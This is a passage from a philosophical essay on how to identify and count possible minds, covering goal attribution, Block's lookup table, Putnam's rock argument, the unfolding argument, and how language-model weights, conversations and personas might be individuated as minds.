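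Every system has some mental state in this sense, because all policies are equally good in an environment where success is impossible. If the system never acts at random, its policy is also the only best one for some environment, such as one where any departure from that policy makes success impossible. The thermostat would then "believe" that one wrong switch makes success impossible. A policy that acts at random can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of non-random policies, and if it is best, they are equally good. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the full mathematics.

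The attributed beliefs can also differ from those of a sensible observer. Suppose a system succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters situation X, and otherwise enters situation Y. It cannot tell X from Y. Action A would produce a second success in X, and action B would produce a first success in Y. Because only the first success counts, the best choice is B, as if the system were sure it was in Y, even though an observer would consider X more likely.

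McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*, because being the best policy for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. One reply is to give simpler goals more weight. A goal made to fit one policy would then get little weight, because it has to spell out the whole policy. McGregor and colleagues agree that the thermostat's strange belief would be a poor explanation, but their framework has no way to rank explanations. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds an internal constraint by checking whether the system's physical states can consistently stand for beliefs that guide its actions.

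Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018) that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They divide an agent into a goal and a planner, which turns goals into policies and may do so badly. The maze-solver's policy could come from any of these pairs:

- a good planner that wants to reach the exit
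- a perfectly bad planner that wants to avoid the exit
- a good planner that wants to make exactly these turns
- a planner that ignores its goal and makes exactly these turns

The second pair is only slightly longer to describe than the first, since it reverses the goal and the planner. The third and fourth pairs need only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the goal produces the policy. The complexity of the third and fourth pairs is therefore within a constant of the minimum, and the constant depends on the reference machine. An accurate account of a person's desires and biases could be longer than either of them.

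The fourth pair is what Orseau and colleagues call a device, so the difficulty affects whether a system has a goal as well as which goal it has. Their test avoids this difficulty by assuming in advance that the planner takes the best action apart from random errors. This assumption is reasonable, but behaviour alone can't justify it, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some such assumption is always necessary. MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids part of the problem because it counts seeking the exit and avoiding it equally. McCarthy suggested accepting a belief only if every reasonably good scheme includes it. Under that rule, the robot has no goal if all four pairs count as reasonably good.

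### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can judge whether a system has agency without making assumptions. On the account they use, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice, and together these choices make up a frame of reference.

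A thermostat's boundary might include only the sensor and the switch, or also the heater. Whether the thermostat causes its own actions depends on which variables are in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, so someone has to decide which goals are meaningful. Even a working thermostat is adaptive only in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, since it always follows the same rule.

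Kenton and colleagues accept that their test depends on the choice of variables. One of their examples is a learning system with an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which predicts the rewards. In a detailed model, these are two agents, each with its own goal, while a coarser model contains only one agent. They regard both models as accurate, so the number of agents depends on the level of detail.

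Agency can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of taste. Speed depends on one too, and physicists still measure it and convert the result from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues do not yet have such a conversion for agency, and they leave an exact definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to future work. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples don't show this. Dennett's approach suggests choosing the frame that gives the best predictions, and Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that an experimenter can clearly measure and change. Once the frame is fixed, an experiment can show whether something is an agent. Reversing the heater shows that the thermostat doesn't adapt but that the thermostat and its designers together do, so people who disagree about whether it is an agent may have drawn the boundary in different places.

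## Judging a mind by its internal workings

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a robot that plans its route and a lookup table that gives the same responses are the same agent. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

### Block's lookup table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues against defining intelligence by behaviour alone. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He first improves the definition he wants to refute, so that intelligence is the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Paralysed people and people who pretend to be stupid have this capacity even though they don't show it. His argument has five premises:

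1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A large enough team could therefore list all those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps in the style of Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
3. A machine could store this list. After each remark, it would find the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, pick one at random and type its next sentence.
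4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, so it has the capacity.
5. The machine is not intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. Block extends the argument beyond typed replies to behaviour in general. If a robot's eyes send it pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, it can see only finitely many things in a given time, so a table could store a response to each.

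Premise 5 is the most open to doubt. Block supports it with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. The machine likewise repeats what its programmers thought of. Block adds that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers, so his real reason for calling it unintelligent is that its processing is too simple. He does not say how rich the processing has to be, only that it need not resemble ours, since Martians with quite different mechanisms could still be intelligent.

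### The size of the table

Suppose a machine receives one of two percepts at each step, such as a thermostat's "cold" and "warm", and has to respond to each of the first 1,000. Its table needs an entry for every possible history of percepts. There are 2 histories after the first step, 4 after the second and 8 after the third, so the total is

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 2

or about 2 × 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. At one percept per second, the table would run out in under 17 minutes, whereas the thermostat's own rule gives the same responses and fits on one line.

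Storing every possible conversation would take even more space. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He points out that storing only one reply to each remark would save a great deal of space. If the speakers take turns, that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

A table of replies grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a person needs only one brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011) that behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence, because a table that covered a long conversation would be too large to exist.

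Block's main answer is that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence is a claim about what the word means, so one imaginable counterexample refutes it. He also considers adding a condition that the system must avoid exponential growth. This condition is about how the system works inside, so anyone who accepts it has given up defining intelligence by behaviour. He also does not think it would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer that predicted a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in their body might not need exponentially more resources for a longer conversation. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, though he admits he has not fully argued for this.

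Both sides can be right, because they answer different questions. A set of all possible minds includes minds that could never exist in our universe, so the lookup table's size is no reason to exclude it. But its size is a good reason to think that a real system that converses well for hours does not work by looking up whole conversations.

### The rock that runs every program

A second argument concerns implementation, the relation between a physical system and a program it runs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains and criticises the construction Putnam used to support this claim.

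Putnam maps the states of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 onto an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. He groups all the states the rock passes through in each minute and matches each group with A or B.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
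|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of physical states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

"Being in A" now means being in group 1, 3, 5 or 7, and "being in B" means being in group 2, 4 or 6. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. Other mappings would give any other sequence. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, the rock has every mind that a finite automaton could have. Searle's argument about the wall leads to the same conclusion in less detail.

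Chalmers replies that the rock matches only what the automaton did on one occasion, while the automaton's rules also cover what it would have done in other circumstances. If one rule leads from state C to state D, the rock needs a physical state for C that would lead to one for D, even if C never occurs in those seven minutes. Putnam's mapping provides no such state. The steps that did occur are unreliable too, because a passing lorry might have shaken the rock into a state outside all seven groups.

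Chalmers then answers his own objections. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position someone sets. The clock makes the steps reliable, and each dial position supplies another sequence of physical states to match with automaton states not yet used. Any object with both parts implements every automaton that receives no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since they follow a fixed path like a wind-up toy.

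Automata with inputs are harder for the clock to implement, because it would go through the same states whatever the input. But a system can still count as implementing one too easily if it has a dial, records all its inputs and gives the right outputs. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. With a recorder and a dial attached, the first machine implements the second. Block's lookup table may also implement every automaton with the same behavior, because the machine's place in the table records everything it has received.

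### States with parts

Chalmers's solution is to describe minds with automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value can depend on the present values of the others. For example, a two-digit binary counter goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then returns to 00. The right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes whenever the right digit is 1. A clock hand with four positions goes through a matching cycle, but it does not implement the counter because it has no separate part for each digit. Two suitably wired switches do implement it. Very few physical systems would implement an automaton with as many interacting parts as a brain.

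Some false implementations are still logically possible. In these, every part must keep a record of every other part, so a system with three parts triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers is fairly content that no such system could exist, although the logical possibility troubles him. Block did not let defenders of behaviourism dismiss his table on the grounds that it could not exist. Chalmers suggests ruling out the false implementations by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details for later work. His condition about separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move data from place to place in memory.

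Other philosophers question whether unused rules should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that, for a limited time, every open physical system goes through the states of an automaton running a program. If a mind depends only on what actually happens, this is enough to bring back Putnam's problem. Chalmers mentions that Tim Maudlin raised a similar doubt in 1989. Disconnecting an idle part of a system changes what the system would have done, but it is hard to see how this could change what the system is experiencing now. Chalmers points out that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. This example is convincing for thinking, which seems to involve being able to respond to other inputs, but less so for experience.

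One object can also run several automata at once. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, considers this a problem for the claim that running the right automaton is enough to have a mind. Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two suitable programs would have two minds, and suggests ascribing each mind to a physical system paired with an automaton.

A list of possible minds therefore needs more than strings of symbols and a reference machine to run them on. A program belongs to an object only if the object implements it. If Putnam were right, every rock would have every mind on the list. Chalmers's account avoids this but requires each entry to specify the mind's parts and how they interact.

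### World models

Behaviour can show what information a system must contain, although it does not determine how the system works. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's policy contains an approximate model of its environment if the agent can reach a wide enough range of goals. The model gives the probability of each possible next state after every action in every state.

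The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent can see the state and never acts at random. Goals given to the agent can be sequences of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences. A goal's *depth* is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

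The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot tries to move right from the middle of three icy squares, returning there after each attempt, and an experimenter wants to know how often it succeeds. The true probability is 0.75. The robot can press button A to bet on at most r successes in ten attempts, or button B to bet on more than r. When r is 7, bet B wins with probability 0.53, so a perfect robot presses B. When r is 8, bet A wins with probability 0.76, so it presses A. From the switch at 8, the experimenter estimates the probability at about 0.8. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 75, which gives the correct value of 0.75.

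If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p at 0.75 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0065 for depth 10,001. An agent that cares only about the next step can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely that is, so its policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

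Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. Even so, the average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Above that rate, an agent could choose between the bets at random, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also covers environments that the agent cannot fully see, including ones where every state looks the same. The extension works there because the goals refer to the real states and have no time limit, so the agent can choose the right bet and then wander at random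 until it wins or loses, perhaps without ever knowing which. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the environment.

The theorem does not refute Block, because the method uses only the agent's answers and would extract the same model from a lookup table that gave the same answers. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists in the policy, but they make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan. A planner might store the model in one place and consult it, while a lookup table would spread the same information over an enormous number of entries.

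### The unfolding argument

Some theories of consciousness depend on this kind of internal difference. According to integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, networks with feedback are conscious and networks without it never are. *The unfolding argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses results from the theory of computation to argue that such theories are either false or outside science.

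The argument relies on the fact that a network without feedback can copy the behaviour of one with feedback for any fixed number of steps. Suppose a network has to report whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. A single unit with feedback can do this by sending its last answer back to itself and changing it whenever a 1 arrives. A network without feedback can do the same job with a row of copies of that unit, each of which handles one input and passes its answer to the next. A thousand inputs need about a thousand copies, so the unfolded network is far smaller than a lookup table.

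A conscious network and its unfolded copy would answer every question in the same way, including questions about their experiences, so no experiment on their behaviour could show that only one of them was conscious. Defenders of integrated information theory reply that behaviour is not the only evidence. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) reports that some of these defenders consider the argument behaviourist and think it fair to use what is known about the inside of a human being when comparing a person with a black box.

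This reply challenges the weakest premise, that measurements of brain activity cannot count as tests of a theory of consciousness. Such measurements would easily tell the two networks apart, and ruling them out would also cause trouble for many other theories. For example, some theories explain consciousness by a global workspace, which makes information available throughout the brain, and a lookup table could match a person's behaviour without having one. But defenders still need a reason to believe that feedback is a sign of consciousness, and the obvious source is people's reports of their experiences. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that these reports cannot help. They argue that if integrated information theory is true, consciousness has no effect on anything measurable, so reports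 of experience are unreliable. Since the theory takes its axioms from such reports, accepting the theory would mean rejecting the reports it is based on.

The same difficulty applies to Block's table, since no behavioural test could confirm that it is unintelligent. The difficulty is less serious there because intelligence depends partly on how a system solves problems, and anyone who knows how the table works can see that it solves none. Knowing how the unfolded network works, however, does not show whether it has experiences.

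## When two programs are the same mind

A conscious network and its unfolded copy give the same answers but work differently. Whether they count as one mind or two depends on the rule for deciding when two programs are the same. There are at least four candidates:

- Same text: the programs consist of the same symbols in the same order.
- Same structure: each state of one program matches a state of the other, and matched states respond to every input with the same output and then move to matched states.
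- Same behaviour: the programs give the same output for every possible history of inputs.
- Same architecture: the programs have the same structure apart from the data they store.

These rules give different counts even for a tiny program. Program A stores the digit 3 under the name n. It reads a digit, answers "yes" if the digit equals n and "no" otherwise, and waits for the next one. Three other programs each change one detail of A. Program B uses the name m, Program C adds an idle step before each answer, and Program D stores a 4. All four belong to a family of 2,600 programs, one for each combination of a name (any of 26 letters), a stored digit (any of ten) and a delay (0 to 9 steps).

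| Rule | Which of A, B, C and D are the same | Count among the four | Count in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | None | 4 | 2,600 |
| Same structure | A and B | 3 | 100 |
| Same behaviour | A, B and C | 2 | 10 |
| Same architecture | A, B and D | 2 | 10 |

Programs with the same text always have the same structure, and programs with the same structure always behave alike. The architecture rule doesn't fit into this sequence, because it treats A and D as the same mind even though their outputs differ for the digit 3, and treats A and C as different minds even though their outputs always match. The behaviour rule treats A and C as the same mind only if speed doesn't count as behaviour. This rule is hard to apply because no general procedure can determine whether any two given programs behave alike.

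Doyle's classes of minds use a version of the structure rule. Doyle wants the members of a class to be "isomorphic in some natural sense", but does not specify which sense. A soda machine that takes foreign coins seems to have the same organisation as one that takes nickels and dimes, so perhaps the matching can relabel inputs as well as states. In that case, swapping 3 and 4 turns A into D, and the family has only 10 classes under the structure rule instead of 100.

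### One differing fact

Yampolskiy proposes that a single differing fact is enough to make two minds different. He argues from identical twins, who have the same genes but different minds because they have had different experiences. By this rule, A and D are different minds. A copied mind also becomes different from the original as soon as either learns something the other doesn't know.

He accepts that, taken to the extreme, the rule means that learning anything turns a mind into a different one. Even looking up the time of a bus would make someone a new mind. The rule therefore counts the momentary states of minds, and a program with 1,000 bits of memory could pass through up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰¹. The example of twins doesn't require so strict a rule, because twins have separate brains and a lifetime of different experiences. A common alternative, which Derek Parfit developed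 in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), links a person's successive states through memories, intentions and character, so a person can learn things and remain the same person.

Yampolskiy is inconsistent about when two minds are the same. He counts a mind with an added delay as a new design, but he also claims that two minds able to predict each other perfectly must be identical. Programs A and C have different delays, but anyone who knew one could predict every answer of the other.

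He also suggests a test for whether a copy of a mind, perhaps running on different hardware, is identical to the original. The original asks the copy about things only the original should know, such as passwords, preferences or recent dreams. They communicate by text so the copy's hardware doesn't bias the original's judgment. In another version, a third party questions both minds and compares their answers.

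Yampolskiy warns that questions about the body can mislead, since a person and a robot may give different answers to "Are you hungry?" The examiner therefore has to decide which facts belong to the mind and which to its body, and the one-fact rule doesn't help with that. The test also covers only the questions someone thinks to ask, so a copy that has lost one childhood memory could pass, although it is a different mind under the rule. Even a perfect copy would stop being identical during the test, because one mind would remember asking the questions and the other answering them.

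### Two runs of one program

If two computers run exactly the same program, all four rules count one program, but there may still be two minds. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks a related question about two brains in identical states. He calls the view that they have two streams of experience "Duplication" and the view that they have only one "Unification".

Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing to the consequences of Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so preventing pain would not be a reason to avoid making the copy. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as he considers likely. Chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

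Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 K even if it is really 2.7 K. A reading of 2.7 K is good evidence because these mistaken observers are very rare. If identical experiences count only once, however many people have them, the mistaken readings are no longer rare.

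One objection to these arguments is that a view can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. Bostrom replies that the question may get part of its meaning from ethics and the theory of evidence, because without them it might be merely verbal. If so, his arguments are relevant, but Duplication is also partly a decision about how to count. His other argument, which doesn't depend on this reply, is that it would be odd if a brain's ability to produce an experience depended on whether an identical brain existed in a distant galaxy.

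To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines splitting a computer that runs a conscious program. He first draws an imaginary plane along the middle of every wire, which changes nothing. He then puts a thin sheet of insulation in the plane. No current was crossing it, so the signals stay the same. But if something had blocked one half of a wire before, the current would have gone round through the other half. With the insulation in place it can't, and the two halves can respond separately to different inputs. Moving the halves apart makes no further difference, so he concludes that the second mind appears with the insulation. The number of minds then depends on what the wires would have done under other conditions, as in Chalmers's reply to Putnam about the rock.

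### Fractions of a mind

An engineer could insulate the computer one component at a time. Bostrom thinks that larger and larger parts of the experience would then be duplicated, each of them completely. He derives fractional numbers of experiences from a different case, a computer with unreliable components.

Suppose each component of a computer, such as one that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, works correctly 99% of the time. A sequence of 1,000 operations will then go right about once in 23,000 attempts. In that lucky run, the computer goes through the same states as a reliable one. If the components' outputs were pure chance, a lucky run would only imitate the program. Bostrom considers it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability between these extremes. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls gradually as reliability falls,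 and that a run might produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind. A pain in such a mind would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

Bostrom doesn't explain how to convert a reliability of 99% into a number of minds, and many different curves fall smoothly from 1 to 0. The argument also assumes that unused abilities matter. Someone who agrees with Bishop that only actual events count will find a whole mind in every lucky run and see no reason for the insulation to create a second.

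There may instead be no fact about whether an unreliable computer has run the program. Bostrom replies that fractions could make our concept of mind precise enough for such cases. In "When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number", Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson allow both fractions and indeterminate counts. They argue that on many naturalistic theories, the processes behind consciousness are too complex to guarantee a whole number of subjects, and that whole numbers may be an accident of how vertebrates are built. Nobody can imagine being an indeterminate number of subjects, but they consider this weak evidence against the possibility, because anyone who tries is looking for one definite point of view where there isn't one.

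### Weights, conversations and characters

These choices matter in practice for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, using billions of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Many computers can run the same weights at once, and each can handle many conversations. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several units that could count as one mind, if language models have minds at all. Some of these units involve a *persona*, a stable character with its own values and traits.

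Suppose Ann starts a conversation with model M on server 1, and the provider then switches her to model N on server 2. Both models behave as helpful assistants. Ben talks only to model M, but his conversation moves from server 1 to server 3, and the assistant gradually turns into a character that claims to be conscious.

| Unit | What stays the same | Minds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights | 2 |
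| Physical instance | Weights and hardware | 3 |
| Virtual instance | Weights and conversation | 3 |
| Thread | Conversation | 2 |
| Instance-persona | Weights, conversation and persona | 4 |
| Model-persona | Weights and persona | 3 |

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, listed in the table as threads. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model as the interlocutor because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He rejects physical instances because a conversation can move between servers in different states. He prefers threads to virtual instances because Ann's interlocutor should survive the switch to model N.

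Beckmann and Butlin disagree about Ann's case. They count a new mind when the model changes, because a model stores intermediate results as it processes text and uses them in later predictions. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and Claude ended the line with "starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after the first two words, it would have received those words but not the stored plan, and might have ended the line with "habit".

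When a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually recomputes almost identical results from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin think one virtual instance could survive the move, though they admit that it could also be counted as two. They also use the stored results to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected to form a lasting mind. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction after 100 pieces of text draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier results. These links provide more continuity than the transcript alone, but their number doesn't establish how much continuity a mind needs.

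Ben's case raises the question of whether a new persona is a new mind. Beckmann and Butlin experimented on Qwen 3 32B, an open model, in a conversation where it had come to claim it was conscious. They altered only the results stored from its own earlier replies, shifting them towards the helpful assistant persona. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model". This preliminary finding suggests that a persona persists partly through stored results. It doesn't show that a persona is a mind, because human personalities have physical causes too. Phineas Gage's personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but people usually consider him the same person. Like Gage, Ben's chatbot keeps its earlier memories when its character changes, which favours counting one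 mind throughout.

The model-persona view goes further and treats the same persona in separate conversations as one mind. Like the architecture rule, it ignores differences in memory, so if two users told the persona contradictory things, one mind could believe both. It also depends on clear boundaries between personas, but the evidence for them is limited. The main study of how personas are arranged inside models covered 275 roles in three open models.

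A familiar style is not enough to identify an individual either. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares recognising Claude's manner to recognising the guitarist David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar solo. Both can be imitated, by another model or another guitarist. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) treats characters more seriously as minds, but locates them in the conversation rather than inside the model, by analogy with a game of Dungeons & Dragons.

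The best unit may depend on why someone is counting. Beckmann and Butlin report that Register (2025) requires artificial moral patients, AI systems whose interests would matter morally, to have reasonably coherent desires, because something without coherent interests can't be helped or harmed. This favours counting personas over counting conversations in which the character changes completely. The choice would matter to a user who lost a conversation with a favourite character and later got the same model to play it again. The user would be talking to the same mind on the model-persona view, but to a new mind with a familiar personality on the thread view.

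## How many possible minds there are and whether they can be listed

Yampolskiy gives three short proofs that there are infinitely many possible minds. Each takes one mind and keeps changing it:

- **Favourite number.** A mind has a favourite number N. Copy the mind, replace N with N + 1, and repeat.
- **Delay.** Add a pause of 1 nanosecond after every step of the mind's program, then make it 2 nanoseconds, then 3.
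- **Body.** Give the mind one more sensor or limb each time.

In "The Universe of Minds", Roman Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program. Since every program can be written as a whole number, he concludes that minds are an infinite subset of the whole numbers and therefore countable.

Each proof needs a rule for when two programs are the same mind, and each needs something unlimited. Two programs that differ only in their favourite number are different minds if one differing fact or one different answer to a question is enough, but they are the same mind if only architecture counts. A series of programs with ever larger favourite numbers also needs unlimited memory, because each digit takes about 3.3 bits to store.

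Adding a delay makes a new mind only if speed is part of what distinguishes one mind from another. In Legg and Hutter's theory it isn't, so all the delayed versions are the same agent. The proof also needs unlimited time, because the pauses soon become longer than the age of the universe. The third proof needs unlimited hardware and counts the body as part of the mind. This is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's test for copied minds, in which the examiner is supposed to give little weight to questions about the body.

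It is even easier to prove that there are infinitely many possible minds if any difference in program text counts as a different mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that any program can be padded with instructions that add a number and then subtract it again. There are infinitely many numbers to choose from, so every program has infinitely many versions that do the same thing.

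### Counting policies

Counting minds by their behaviour can give a different number from counting them by their programs. Suppose a thermostat receives one reading, "cold" or "warm", and turns the heat on or off. It has four possible policies: always on, always off, on when cold, and on when warm. Infinitely many programs produce these four policies.

With two readings in a row, a policy assigns on or off to each of six histories, two of length one and four of length two, so there are 2⁶ = 64 policies. For m readings, there are 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ = 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 2 histories and 2^(2ᵐ⁺¹ − 2) policies.

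| Steps (m) | Histories to answer | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 10 | 2,046 | about 10⁶¹⁶ |

The table assumes that a policy responds only to percepts and never acts at random. In Legg and Hutter's definition, a policy also responds to the agent's own past actions, including actions it would never have taken. That raises the count for two steps from 64 to 1,024, but the extra policies differ only in situations that cannot arise while the agent follows its policy. If random choices are allowed, a thermostat could turn the heat on with any probability between 0 and 1, so even a single step has uncountably many policies.

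If the agent never stops, there are uncountably many policies even without randomness. Any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s gives a policy that ignores its percepts and follows the sequence, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Only countably many of these policies can be computed by a program. The number of possible minds can be finite, countable or uncountable, depending on how long they run, whether they may act at random and whether they must be computable.

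### Physical limits

Physics may make the number finite for minds of limited size. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein used black holes to derive a limit on the entropy of any object with a given radius and energy. Physicists often read it as a limit on information:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, R is the radius of a sphere around the object, E is its total energy, including the energy of its mass, c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* applies the formula to a 1.5 kg brain, treated as a sphere of radius 6.7 cm. The limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 7.8 × 10⁴¹ different states.

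This limit is very generous, because it covers everything of that size and mass, and hardly any of those states would be a working brain. *Genesis*, a physics paper, puts the limit for a whole human being at about 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits and adds that people actually hold far less. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd describes a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that works as fast as physics allows. He calculates its memory from the entropy it would have as a hot gas of matter and radiation, at about a billion degrees, and gets only about 10³¹ bits.

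Even on the generous figure, most policies are too complex for a brain-sized object to carry out. Two agents that respond differently to the same history must start in distinguishable states, so the number of different deterministic agents that could occupy a region is at most the number of distinguishable states it has. By the formula above, 140 binary readings already allow more policies than a brain-sized object has states, and nearly all of those policies would need a larger object.

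Some writers doubt that the bound limits information. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) objects that people move too readily from entropy to information, and often don't specify which kind of entropy they mean. *Universe creation on a computer* argues that a region with finite entropy could still have infinitely many states, each representing something different.

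The second objection is right about states but matters less for minds. A single quantum bit has a continuum of states, but no measurement can reliably tell more than two of them apart. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) estimates how often brains might form by chance. It therefore counts only distinguishable states, and requires 2ᴮ of them to store B bits. It is hard to see how two brains could differ in what they think, such as their favourite number, if nothing could ever tell them apart, including the brains themselves.

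Yampolskiy accepts that physical limits may produce a largest mind, although the abstract set has none. The limit depends on the size of the region. If the universe has unlimited space and matter, there is no largest mind, and the number of possible minds is again infinite. The part of the universe that could have contributed to a computation so far is finite, and Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that it can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits.

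### Infinitely complex machines

Other universes might have no such limits. Steinhart (2007), in *Infinitely Complex Machines*, extends Doyle's project of mapping every possible mind to minds that complete infinitely many steps, though he doesn't claim that any exist. His basic example is an accelerating Turing machine, which takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for the next, and half as long for each step after that. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, it finishes infinitely many steps in one second.

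Such a machine can do things that no ordinary program can, such as find out whether any given program ever stops. It writes 0 on its tape, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After one second, the tape shows the right answer. But the method needs a rule for what happens at the end of the second. A machine that keeps switching a symbol between 0 and 1 has no final step, so nothing it has done determines what the tape should show. Steinhart stipulates that the tape is then blank.

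A Turing machine that works alone doesn't interact with anything, so Steinhart also defines infinite state machines. Each has a set of inputs, an infinite set of states and a set of outputs. One function gives the next state for every combination of input and state, and another gives the output. The functions don't have to be computable, so there are uncountably many such machines even if each has only countably many states. Steinhart also imagines robots with infinitely dense brains, in which there is always another neuron between any two, and with endlessly branching limbs that have as many tips as there are real numbers.

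Steinhart finally considers a hierarchy of minds in which each simulates the one below it, continuing through all the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers beyond infinity. In standard set theory the ordinals are too numerous to form a set, so if every level contained a different mind, not even an infinite number could count them. Steinhart admits that he has no argument that this hierarchy exists, but it does show that Yampolskiy's conclusion that minds are countable follows from his decision to admit only programs.

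### Testing every number

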